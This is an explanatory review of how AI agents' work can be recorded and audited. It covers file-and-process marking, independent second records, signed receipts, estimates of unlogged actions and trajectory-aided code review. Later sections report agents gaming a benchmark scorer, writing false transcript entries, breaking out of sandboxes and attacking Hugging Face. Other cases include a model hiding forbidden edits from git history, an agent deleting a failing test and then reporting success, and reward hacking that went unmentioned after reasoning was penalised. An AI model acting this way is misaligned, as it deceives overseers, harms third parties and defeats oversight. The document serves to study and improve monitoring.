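An agent's work often outlasts its processes. For example, an agent might save the wrong quarterly total at 10:02, and a reporting program outside its process tree might read it that evening. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies such delayed effects as a weakness of AgentSight, since neither process ancestry nor timing connects them to the agent.

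Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, address this by marking files as well as processes. They start by marking the agent's own process and then apply four rules:

- A process that a marked process starts is also marked.
- When a marked process writes to a file, the file becomes marked.
- When any process reads a marked file, that process becomes marked.
- When a marked process ends, the process that started it becomes marked.

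Write m = 1 for a marked process or file and m = 0 for an unmarked one. Whenever influence may pass from u to v, the program updates v's mark by

m_v ← m_v ∨ m_u

where ∨ means "or", so v is marked afterwards if either was marked before. The program attaches a file's mark to the kernel's internal object for the file and not to its name, so the mark survives renaming. It updates marks only after an operation succeeds, which means that a refused attempt to write a file leaves no false link.

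In the sales example, the agent's process would mark the summary file, and the file would mark the reporting program that evening. An investigator could then trace the wrong figure in the report back to the agent, even if the agent had stopped hours earlier.

Cui and colleagues tested this with a prepared task in which an agent's script wrote and renamed a file, and an unrelated program later read it. The agent application's log ended before that point. Each of Agent-Warden's two versions reconstructed the whole chain in 30 out of 30 runs on each of two types of processor. This shows that the rules work as designed on a known example, but the test did not measure how often they produce correct links in everyday use.

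The marks are deliberately broad. A program that reads a marked file becomes marked even if it ignores the contents, and a parent process becomes marked even if it doesn't use its child's result. On a shared machine, marks could spread so widely that they would be little help in identifying who caused what. Agent-Warden also doesn't cover every way programs exchange data, and its file marks can disappear when the machine restarts or runs short of memory. It doesn't record what the user asked for, so Cui and colleagues present it as a complement to AgentSight.

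AgentLoupe, a system by Bao and colleagues, combines the two approaches. It gives each exchange with the model its own label and passes that label through processes, files and network connections, so an investigator could trace a file to a particular request and not just to the agent. Bao and colleagues haven't yet measured how many of the system's links are false or missing.

### When one operator controls both writers

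A second record protects against a faulty or dishonest harness, but an operator who runs both the harness and the second recorder could change both records. Dai and colleagues assume an honest operator for most of their tests and acknowledge that, without an outside copy, their ledger is only a consistency check. Placing a recorder in the kernel doesn't solve this, because the operator usually administers the machine.

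The model provider can supply an outside copy of the model calls. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 calls from the GPT-5.5 runs with three harnesses, and all were identical to the ledger's. For the other two harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of calls, though all of those matched. The copies also cover only the exchange with the model. They can show that the model's output included a request to delete 40 rows, but not whether the harness deleted them.

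For actions, the natural outside party to keep a record is whoever receives them. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that a service receiving a request from an agent should sign a receipt with its own key. The receipt contains the type of action, the time, the result, and hashes of the input and output. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner (who may be a customer of the operator) can read it, and publishes it in a public append-only log.

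The service needs the owner's encryption key, but it can't rely on the agent to provide it, because the agent might supply someone else's. Figuera therefore puts the owner's key inside the signed token that gives the agent access to the service. If anyone swaps the key, the token's signature no longer verifies.

If another company hosted the sales table, it would issue a receipt for the deletion at 10:02, and the operator could neither forge nor remove that receipt. If the operator hosted the table, no outsider would be there to sign one. Figuera also acknowledges that a service could collude with the operator, and that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. The second problem seems more serious for now, since customers would have to persuade each service to do extra work for their benefit.

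How independent the second writer has to be depends on whom the auditor distrusts. In Zhao's example, the firm's IT department exports the gateway log and a separate identity team exports the approval log. This separation may be enough for a manager checking the team that runs the agent. A customer who suspects the whole firm would need a record from outside it. The signed hardware statements that Bindschaedler and colleagues propose would fall between these two options, though a stolen signing key would undermine them.

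### Privacy and cost

A complete second record is also a second copy of all the sensitive data the agent handles. Dai and colleagues' comparison needs the exact text of messages and tool outputs, which could include passwords on a developer's machine or patient files in a hospital. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends that records be "tamper-evident enough for audit and minimal enough for privacy", and that users, developers and auditors have different access to them.

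Zhao suggests keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs. For the email policy, these would be the recipient, the time, the sender and a hash of the attachment, so the gateway wouldn't have to keep the email's text. But an operator can leave out too much. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records a database call without its query or results, so nobody can reconstruct what the agent did. An operator should therefore work out what questions an auditor may need to answer before deciding what to leave out.

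The ledger in Dai and colleagues' tests had to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked. Their actual system used 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the system kept each version. The proxy added about a thousandth of a second to each model call. The operating-system recorders also took little extra time, with one exception:

| Recorder | Added running time |
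|---|---|
| AgentSight, in Zheng and colleagues' tests | 0.4–4.9% |
| AgentSight, in Bao and colleagues' tests | 1.7–4.5% |
| Agent-Warden | 0.2–3.5% |
| AgentLoupe | 4.5–8.0% |
| ExecWeave's portable recorder | 62–409% |

The tasks differed, so small differences between the rows mean little. ExecWeave's portable recorder is designed to run on Windows and macOS as well as Linux. It repeatedly checks what is running instead of receiving events from the kernel. It is slow and, like scheduled snapshots, can miss short-lived activity. On Linux, at least, running time is a weak reason not to have a second party write the record.

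Reliability may be a bigger problem with a separate recorder. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a recorder that is designed never to delay the agent, so it drops events when it can't reach its storage. The developers of another system, a gateway for language models, reported that their first logging queue silently lost data in production. An operator can avoid such gaps by stopping the agent whenever the recorder fails. That interruption is probably justified for payments or deletions but excessive for reading a public web page.

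### Actions that no writer records

A second writer can only record what passes through it. An agent might use a tool that runs on the model provider's computers, or ask a remote service to do something the local machine can't observe. Wong and Chen therefore treat a missing local event as a limit of the recorder, not as evidence that nothing happened.

Operators can narrow these gaps by limiting what the agent can reach. In the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues confined each harness to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs with the first three harnesses. They also gave the harness and the environment recorder separate database accounts, so the harness couldn't write the recorder's entries. Such limits are practical for a coding task in a sandbox, but harder to apply to an assistant that needs email, a browser and a dozen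 company systems.

If several incomplete records exist, an auditor can at least estimate how much is missing from all of them. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, uses capture-recapture, a statistical method that estimates a hidden total from the overlap between incomplete lists. In its simplest form, if one list contains n₁ actions, another contains n₂, and m actions are on both, the estimated total is

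N = n₁n₂ / m

Suppose an agent's activity logs contain 90 actions. The final state of its files and databases shows traces of 60 actions, and 54 of those are also in the logs. The logs therefore contain 90% of the actions that left traces. If they also contain 90% of all the agent's actions, the total is 90 / 0.9 = 100. The logs and traces together show 96 different actions, so about four are missing from both.

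Theodoro tested a version of this by replaying recorded agent sessions while repeatedly shutting down and restarting parts of the logging system. The sessions included many corrections and reversals, and about 40% of actions left no trace in the final state. The estimated range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their data. Counting all of those as failures would give 269 of 300, which does not clearly meet the study's 90% target. Without the final state as a second source, the range contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs.

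The estimate can also fail without warning. In a simulation where the logs were a fifth more likely to lose actions that the final state couldn't show, the range contained the true number only 19% of the time, yet it was barely wider than before. The method is therefore better suited to accidental losses than to deliberate concealment, where someone may choose which actions to leave out. It also estimates only how many actions are missing, so the auditor in the example would know that about four were missing, but not what they were.

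## Does the path matter if the result can be checked?

A second record takes up storage, creates privacy problems and takes time to read, so an operator could reasonably ask whether anyone needs it. If the sales summary matches the table, the quarter's total is right, however many steps the agent took.

People who would judge an agent by its results can accept that today's tests are incomplete. They think weak tests should be improved, and that a good enough test makes the history of the agent's edits redundant. They argue that any fault worth worrying about affects the finished work, so a reviewer with a spare hour should use it to look for that effect instead of reading about edits the agent has since discarded.

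Their opponents reply that nobody has a test that good. A reviewer has time for only a few of the many possible checks and needs a way to choose them. An attempt that the agent overwrote, or a test that failed twice before it passed, shows which part of the job was difficult, and remaining faults are more likely to be there.

A reviewer who can't run every check should generally run the ones most likely to reveal a fault, given what they know. The agent's trajectory can change their estimates of which those are. Suppose 200 checks are possible and exactly one would reveal the fault. A reviewer with no clues who runs ten of them has a 5% chance of finding it. If a failed test in the trajectory correctly narrows the search to 40 checks, the chance rises to 25%. If the operator's test suite already runs all 200, the trajectory adds nothing. The disagreement over whether the path matters is therefore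 mostly about how complete real tests are.

Testing the finished work can't answer some questions. Benchmarks that score only the final state don't show whether a customer confirmed a return before the agent issued it, or whether the agent caused harm along the way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during security exercises. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Checking only whether an agent solved such an exercise wouldn't show whose computers it had entered.

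An operator may also want to know whether to trust the agent with the next job. Luo and colleagues cite a study in which 10.7% of successful coding runs had a flawed process, such as blind retries or missing checks. Rerunning the tasks would measure reliability more directly, if reruns are practical.

### The same code, reviewed with and without its history

Luo and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether the history helps a reviewer find faults in finished code.

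The researchers needed code with known problems, but public projects with recorded agent sessions had few human review comments. So they had a language model write reference comments, which list the problems a good reviewer should raise. The model compares a first version of the code with a better one and explains what each relevant difference implies about the first version.

To validate this procedure, Luo and colleagues collected 100 pull requests by human programmers from 49 popular repositories. Each had exactly two commits: an initial version and the version the project merged after reviewers commented. They gave GPT-5.5 the request and both versions, but not the reviewers' comments. Over three rounds, its comments covered an average of 81% of the 126 human ones, and every comment it wrote matched something a person had raised. For example, both GPT-5.5 and a human reviewer pointed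 out that the first version of a change to the networking library Alamofire could fail to build on Linux and Windows.

The main study was harder than this validation. In the human pull requests, the second version presumably contained the programmer's response to the comments, so the differences between versions showed what the comments were about. For the agents' code, the better version was a reference solution from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. That solution isn't a repair of the agent's code, so a difference between the two may reflect a fault in the agent's code or just another sound design. The main study also used a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write the comments.

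Three agents each attempted 113 DeepSWE tasks, which gave 339 implementations with their trajectories. Comparing the implementations with the reference solutions produced 882 reference comments: 355 on code by GPT-5.5, 185 on code by GPT-5.6 Sol and 342 on code by Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed all the code through two harnesses, Codex and GitHub Copilot, for six combinations of author and review harness. Every reviewer could inspect the diff and the whole repository, and some also had the trajectory or material taken from it.

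The main measure was recall. If task i has Gᵢ reference comments and the reviewer raises Cᵢ of them, then

R = (C₁ + … + C₁₁₃) / (G₁ + … + G₁₁₃)

| Author of the code | Review harness | Diff only | Full trajectory | Messages only | Evidence-linked map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 27.89% | 31.55% | 36.06% | 36.34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 16.22% | 15.14% | 16.76% | 18.92% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Codex | 26.90% | 28.95% | 30.41% | 36.26% |
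| GPT-5.5 | Copilot | 26.76% | 33.52% | 37.46% | 38.31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Copilot | 16.76% | 16.22% | 21.62% | 18.38% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Copilot | 23.68% | 29.82% | 31.87% | 33.92% |
| Mean | | 23.03% | 25.87% | 29.03% | 30.35% |

The full trajectory raised mean recall by less than three percentage points, and it lowered recall in both combinations where GPT-5.6 Sol had written the code. These drops were small (28 matched comments instead of 30, and 30 instead of 31), so it is fairer to conclude that the trajectory didn't help there than that it did harm. One possible reason is that the same model wrote and reviewed the code, so the reviewer may have accepted the author's assumptions. Another is that the stronger model left fewer faults, and those may have been harder to trace.

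Reviewers with the full trajectory also read little of it. Their tool calls returned only about 10% of its text.

### Turning a trajectory into questions

The other two columns in the table show ways of making the material easier to use. "Messages only" keeps what the user and the agent wrote and drops the tool calls and outputs. The evidence-linked map is a more elaborate procedure:

1. Before looking at the code, the reviewer goes through the trajectory and lists the task's requirements.
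2. It writes down facts and questions, cites the event behind each one, and separates observations from interpretations.
3. For each important question, it names a place in the code, a case that might break it and a check to run.
4. It then fixes the map and investigates the questions, with at most ten focused checks.
5. A separate pass through the code looks for problems that the map doesn't mention.

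The maps contained a median of eight questions. Nearly 99% of these cited a tool call or output, so the maps did more than restate the user's request. Luo and colleagues also tested two looser procedures. Reviewers who selected their own evidence from the trajectory before reading the code reached 27.83%, and those who read the code before the trajectory reached 27.08%.

In one of the study's examples, the agent worked on FastAPI, a Python framework for web services. FastAPI groups a service's addresses into routers, and one router can contain another. The agent had to add a setting for automatic replies to OPTIONS requests. The setting can be on, off or unset, and an inner router that leaves it unset should use the setting of the router that contains it.

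While the agent was working, a test failed because the wrong setting took precedence. The agent fixed the logic, and all 11 tests in its targeted suite passed. The reviewer's map listed the fix, along with the question of whether the precedence rule still held for nested routers. The reviewer put one router inside another, left the setting unset in both, and turned it on only at the outermost level. The service refused a request it should have answered. When the code copied the inner router, it stored "unset" as "off", so the outer "on" had no effect.

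The failed test gave the reviewer the idea, but a test of the finished code proved the fault, and anyone could have run that test without knowing the history. The faulty line was also in the diff. A supporter of final checks can reasonably say that the suite needed a twelfth test, though it was hard to know which test to add.

The map doesn't replace an ordinary reading of the diff. Across the six combinations, diff-only reviewers matched 428 reference comments, and the map reviewers missed 140 of them, about a third. Some of those misses may be due to chance, since two diff-only reviews of the same code would probably differ too. The averages were fairly stable, though. When Luo and colleagues ran every method three times on GPT-5.5's code with Copilot, the diff alone averaged 27.14%, and messages and the map each averaged 36.71%.

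The gain looks larger for serious faults. GPT-6 Astra picked out the reference comments that directly explained why an implementation had failed DeepSWE's own tests. Mean recall of these comments was 22.90% with the diff, 30.81% with messages and 40.40% with the map. But there were only 51 such comments, an average of 17 per author, so the 17.5-point gain from the diff to the map is about three extra comments in a typical combination. The result is encouraging but needs repeating on a larger set.

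The methods differ more in cost than in recall:

| Method | Median cost per review | Median time per review |
|---|---|---|
| Diff only | $0.36–0.56 | 1.9–2.4 minutes |
| Messages only | $0.45–0.60 | 1.9–2.9 minutes |
| Evidence-linked map | $1.13–2.06 | 3.2–7.1 minutes |

For GPT-5.5's code reviewed through Copilot, the map matched 41 more reference comments and messages matched 38 more than the diff alone. If the median costs are typical, each extra comment cost about $3.60 with the map and 24 cents with messages. Most operators should probably start with the messages and keep the map for changes where a missed fault would have serious consequences.

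### What else could explain the gain

The diff-only reviewers didn't receive the task description, but the trajectory contains the user's request, so part of the improvement may come from knowing what the code was supposed to do. That knowledge matters a great deal in the FastAPI case, because the fault is a departure from the intended rule. Reviewers with the full trajectory also had the request and gained only 2.83 points, which suggests that knowing the request doesn't explain all of the improvement. This is weak evidence, however, because they opened so little of the trajectory.

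Effort is another possible explanation. The map reviewers used 2.8 to 6.2 times as many input tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) as the diff-only reviewers, who might have found more if they had used as many. The result for the messages condition is harder to explain this way. With GPT-5.5's code and the Codex harness, reviewers in that condition used about a fifth fewer input tokens than the diff-only reviewers but matched 128 reference comments, compared with 99 for the diff-only reviewers.

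Recall also doesn't measure false alarms. With Copilot and GPT-5.5's code, the map reviewers made 392 comments and covered 136 reference comments, while the diff-only reviewers made 343 and covered 95. The unmatched comments may be good, bad or merely fussy. Luo and colleagues chose not to score them, since a valid comment can easily be missing from the reference list. That is sensible, but it means we don't know how much time a programmer would waste on bad comments. Luo and colleagues cite another study where developers rejected 56.3% of comments from CodeRabbit, an automated reviewer, though not always because the comments were wrong.

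GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the reference comments, reviewed the code and decided which comments matched. A fault the model tends to overlook could therefore be missing from both the reference list and the reviews. People might also use a trajectory differently than the model would. They would skim more and tire sooner, but they might know from experience which failed test to take seriously. Still, the result agrees in direction with Dai and colleagues' finding that model readers name a software fault far more often from the record than from the final code.

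### Mistakes and concealment

The study's good result for messages also can't be extended to agents that hide faults in their code, because nothing in the study suggests that its agents were trying to do so. An honest agent's messages are useful because they reveal what it assumed, but if an agent misreports its work, its messages could lead a reviewer away from the fault.

An agent's report can differ from its reasoning. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026), of the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2%. In one session, an agent had to update a set of integration tests, which check that parts of a program work together. It deleted a failing test that it hadn't managed to convert, then reported the integration tests as converted, although it had noted the removal in its reasoning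 just before the report.

A reviewer who runs the remaining tests would learn nothing about the one the agent deleted. The diff would show the deletion, but not whether the agent thought the test was obsolete. The trajectory shows that the agent knew the test had been failing and left this out of its summary. The reviewer can decide whether to merge the code from the diff alone, but needs the trajectory to decide whether to trust the agent's next summary.

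### When there is too much to read

The amount of work that agents now produce affects how people can oversee it in practice. Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged around 2,500 code changes a day on average in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September. The second figure seems to be a peak, since *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the company's chart as showing about 17,000 changes a day in early September and 30,401 on 9 September. The increase between ordinary days is therefore closer to sevenfold over four months.

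Spending five minutes on each of 30,000 changes a day would take people 2,500 hours, or more than 300 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Models can review the changes more cheaply. At the median costs in Luo and colleagues' study, diff-only reviews of 30,000 changes would cost about $11,000 to $17,000 a day, and reviews with the map about $34,000 to $62,000. These figures are rough, since many of Anthropic's changes are probably smaller than a DeepSWE task, but a large AI company could afford either. Human attention is scarcer, and a large number of doubtful comments would use it up. In a passage Willison quotes, Anthropic calls its use of models to find flaws "incredibly effective in many ways" but also "myopic", because engineers had to stop Claude from over-engineering the system in response to hypothetical concerns.

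Single runs have also grown longer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has built a tool for reading them. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the tool on a run of almost 13 million tokens. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is nearly ten million words, which would take a person about 650 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

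Transect turns such a run into a single timeline. It numbers each output of the main agent as one turn. Programs called structural scanners extract facts that the transcript already contains, such as token use, messages from the human operator and the launch of sub-agents, which do part of the work. Judged scanners use a language model to label what the agent was doing at each turn, using categories that evaluators define beforehand. A reviewer can trace any label or event on the timeline back to the passage it came from.

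In the demonstration, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 had to do a machine-learning research project and write a paper about it. It made 554 tool calls and started 79 sub-agents, which produced 89% of the tokens. According to the timeline, the agent spent a long time on permissions and tools, then built and tested, then repeatedly wrote and reviewed its own work. This last stage took up roughly three quarters of the tokens. The scanner labelled only two of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming hypotheses.

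That last number could mean that the agent did little original thinking, or that the scanner missed it, since each output could have only one main label. Claude Opus 4.7 assigned the labels five times, and they matched on 82% of outputs. Pilditch and colleagues point out that a model can be consistently wrong, and they had no human labels for comparison.

The same demonstration contains a good example of checking the result. Pilditch and colleagues searched public registries for the references in the agent's paper and found only 20 of 46, compared with 60 of 69 for a human-written paper on the same question. Some of the others had matching titles, and a failed lookup doesn't prove that a reference is invented. But this check needed only the finished paper, and it gives a reviewer something more concrete to investigate than the shortage of hypotheses does.

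Following work as it passes between sub-agents is harder. Transect found 922 cases in which one agent session opened a file that another had written, two thirds of them in the paper's own folder. In one case, a sub-agent opened a review with instructions to fix five major and four minor problems. The access record doesn't show whether it fixed them, so a reviewer would have to check the diffs of later edits.

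### Anthropic's mix of methods

Anthropic uses transcripts and code review for different purposes. The internal monitoring appendix of its August 2026 *Risk Report* classifies automated offline monitoring as "asynchronous monitoring" and pull-request reviews as "blocking interventions". Asynchronous monitoring runs separately from the agent's work and doesn't delay it. A pull-request review can stop a change before it is merged, but it covers only work that ends in a pull request. An agent that deletes rows from a live database may never open one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

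The mix of human and automated review also varies with the stakes. Willison reports from a discussion of Claude Code that people still review critical changes to the product, while the team increasingly relies on automated review for the product's "outer layers".

At this scale, reviewers have to choose which transcripts to read. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four security incidents. The fourth was in a set of runs with internet access that the search used to assemble those transcripts had missed. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

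Human review still seems to help at the end of such a process. In an experiment described on its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic tested whether its audit would catch three saboteur models. On its own, the automated auditor exposed one. A person who read some of the transcripts with the highest automated scores for concerning behaviour supplied the evidence needed to catch the other two, so the scores were useful for finding the right transcripts even when the auditor's conclusions were inadequate.

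Outsiders often have less information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's report, so they could judge its reasoning but not check it against the underlying transcripts. They expect future reviews to have different terms.

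### An experiment that would settle it

A better comparison would start with three sets of agent runs. The first would contain known, honest mistakes from ordinary work. In the second, researchers would have an agent leave a fault in place and misreport it, inside a closed test environment. The third would contain no known problems, so that researchers could measure false alarms.

Every reviewer would get the user's request, the finished work and the means to run it. One group would get nothing more, a second would also get the net diff, and a third would get both the net diff and the trajectory. All groups would have the same time or token budget, so the first could run extra tests instead of reading the diff and trajectory. The experiment should include both human and model reviewers, and at least some of the models should come from a different company than the agent.

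A fourth group could get the diff along with the trajectory from a different run on the same task. If a failed test helps mainly because it shows which part of the task is difficult, a failed test from another run should help nearly as much. In that case, an operator could collect common failures once and turn them into tests, without keeping every trajectory for reviewers.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. If two groups find shares p₁ and p₂ of the problems, and each problem goes to only one group, the number of problems needed per group is about

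n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. To tell 23% from 30%, the approximate gap between the diff and the map in Luo and colleagues' study, each group would need about 620 problems of each kind. To tell 23% from 40%, it would need about 110. Showing the same problems to every group, with different reviewers in each, would reduce these numbers.

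If the first group found as many honest mistakes as the third, operators could stop paying for trajectory review of ordinary code and spend the money on tests. The result might well be different for concealed problems. If reviewers with the trajectory missed more of those problems because the agent's explanations reassured them, reviewers should test the work before reading how the agent did it.

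## Do agents alter the record of their own work?

A trajectory is useful to a reviewer only if it roughly matches what happened. If records go wrong only by accident, an operator can fix logging bugs, such as the one that made SWE-agent drop tool calls, and keep versions and backups. In that case, it hardly matters whether the agent can reach the backups. But if agents sometimes alter records on purpose, the operator also needs to protect the backups from the agent, because an agent that wants to hide a deletion has the same reason to delete the backup.

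Deliberate changes also do more damage per entry, because an agent with something to hide would remove the entries a reviewer most needs, whereas an accident is as likely to remove an unimportant entry as an important one.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence comes from an incident in July 2026. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported that an autonomous AI system had attacked it on 11 July. Ten days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack during a test of their hacking ability. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved party's systems entirely on their own.

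*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a six-day investigation that OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carry out on its premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited written reasoning, and took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, which ended on 13 July, and could redact anything not already public. The investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated.

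The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve with the intended flaw. Each agent ran in its own sandbox and wasn't supposed to communicate with the others, but agents found they could leave messages on a shared internal service. About 1,200 of them used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the benchmark scored their work.

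By then the agents could already produce correct flags without solving the tasks. Greenblatt (2026) reports that this took them less than four hours. But they had read the benchmark's paper and wrongly concluded that a scorer would go through each transcript and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They spent days trying to deceive this scorer, but OpenAI ran no such check, and the flags alone would have earned full marks.

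### What they did to their transcripts

At least 20% of the agents in the dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates of around 50% used looser criteria, which also counted some other kinds of tampering with the scorer.

The agents partly learned to make their next steps look legitimate. About 7% of the transcripts contain false entries, in which the recorded command and output don't match what happened. Every case Wijk and colleagues found was a small, obvious test. They found no agent that had used false entries on a large scale to pass off a fake solution as real.

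Many agents also aimed to remove the evidence that they had already seen their flag, but the investigators found no case in which one succeeded. Agents often edited the logs inside their own sandboxes, but this did not affect OpenAI's transcripts, which came from a separate logging system. Several agents guessed this, including one that reasoned that the scorer probably still had the original but that deleting the local copy might help anyway.

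Keeping the transcripts out of the agents' reach therefore seems to have protected old entries but couldn't prevent false new ones. A hash chain wouldn't have helped with those, because they were already false when the logging system wrote them. An independent record of which programs ran, like the one Dai and colleagues collected, might have exposed the mismatch, but it would have had to be kept well outside the sandbox, since some of these agents had broken out of their containers.

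Accidents affected more transcripts than tampering did. Most transcripts are missing a small part of the agent's activity, apparently in part because the containers sometimes reset, and an unknown share end too early. Preventing tampering alone would still have left gaps in most transcripts.

### The evidence that survived

| Record | What happened to it | What it was good for |
|---|---|---|
| Logs inside the sandboxes | Agents often edited them | Little, since a better copy existed |
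| OpenAI's transcripts | Small gaps in most, false entries in about 7% | Following what each agent did |
| Written reasoning in the transcripts | No sign that agents tried to alter it | Finding out why they did it |
| Message board | Agents tried to delete messages, with no known success | Seeing how agents shared work and methods |
| Hugging Face's own records | Hugging Face analysed them itself | Measuring the attack from the victim's side |

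The last of these is a second record, as defined in the earlier sections, because the party the agent acted on kept it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*, Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 hacking actions.

The transcripts and the message board were most useful when the investigators compared them. They drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From the matches, they estimated that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of what those agents did there.

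The comparison doesn't settle whether someone had altered the board. Agents had gained administrator rights on the machines that hosted it by 19 July, and OpenAI didn't make the investigators' copy until 20 July. A copy from before the agents had those rights would have removed the doubt. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the messages in any way that matters, since the agents had little reason to, but can't rule it out.

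Another problem was that many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. It made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and its analyses tended to adopt the point of view of the agent in the transcript. One agent, for example, submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description. The first analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

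The investigators noticed no outright lies by GPT-5.6 Sol but aren't confident that they would have caught any. It would have been safer to have a model from another company read the material, or at least check part of it.

### A git history without the edits

The Hugging Face agents were trying to get past a program, but a case from Anthropic looks more like hiding something from colleagues. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the safety document Anthropic published for one of its models in April 2026, describes a few episodes in which earlier versions of the model did something they appeared to know was forbidden and then tried to cover it up. In one, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to change and made sure the edits didn't appear in the project's git history.

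Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity during these episodes. Features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active alongside the relevant reasoning. Anthropic concludes that the model was aware it was deceiving, even where its written reasoning left this unclear. This evidence is useful because it doesn't rely on what the model wrote. But researchers have to interpret what each feature represents, and they can't tell from a feature for "avoiding suspicion" whose suspicion the model was avoiding.

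The card describes such actions as very rare. The newsletter kenhuangus, which summarises the card, puts the rate below 0.001% of interactions, or one in 100,000, and adds that the episodes came from internal testing. That rate is reassuring for a single user but less so for a large company, where a million interactions a day could still include up to ten such episodes.

A sealed git history wouldn't reveal an edit that never entered it, but comparing the files themselves with their last approved versions would.

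### Penalising what the record shows

The Hugging Face agents put a lot of work into disguising their actions but little into disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read both. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why. They suggest that OpenAI tries not to train on models' written reasoning, so the agents may never have learned to hide it from readers. If so, that training decision gave the investigators their best evidence about the agents' motives.

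A training run at Google gives some idea of how a developer can lose that evidence. The run was small and not part of any production model. The model was supposed to lose reward for "reward hacking", which means getting a high score through a shortcut the task's designers didn't intend, but by accident the penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

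| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks the model didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who judged the run by the model's vocabulary would have thought that the problem was going away. A little arithmetic shows why a penalty like this goes wrong. Let h be the number of shortcuts the model takes and v the share it mentions. A penalty on the written reasoning can only respond to

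h × v

and the model can reduce this product by lowering either number. Shortcuts earn reward, so there is pressure to keep h up and let v fall. Set h to 100 at the start and treat the 26% rise as a rise in the number of shortcuts, which is only approximately right. The mentioned shortcuts then go from about 89 to 80, a drop of a tenth, while the unmentioned ones go from 11 to 46. (The hacking vocabulary fell much further, perhaps because the model went on mentioning shortcuts in blander words.)

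In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is decent evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, though it rests on one small run and one comparison. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

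The same argument probably applies to other parts of a record, although Google's result is only about reasoning. Suppose a developer trains an agent with a penalty whenever its messages admit to deleting a failing test. The agent could learn to leave failing tests in place, or to delete them without saying so. Basing the penalty on a comparison of the test files before and after the run would make deletions harder to hide, because the comparison doesn't depend on the agent's own account. An agent that could alter the files or the comparison could still avoid the penalty, so developers should keep at least one source of evidence out of training and use it only for audits.

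### Why would an agent do this?

Agents did most of the tampering in the Hugging Face incident to score well. Whenever Wijk and colleagues found an agent explaining why it wanted to change its transcript, the aim was to trick the automated scorer, not a person. Agents that believed they had spoiled their chances by seeing the flag were often the most eager to alter old entries, which also fits this explanation.

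Some agents acted to help other agents rather than to raise their own scores. They tested ways to falsify a transcript, even though this could crash their own runs, and wrote in their reasoning about helping "peers" and "the collective". This makes the behaviour harder to predict from incentives, because an agent with nothing left to gain may still help others tamper.

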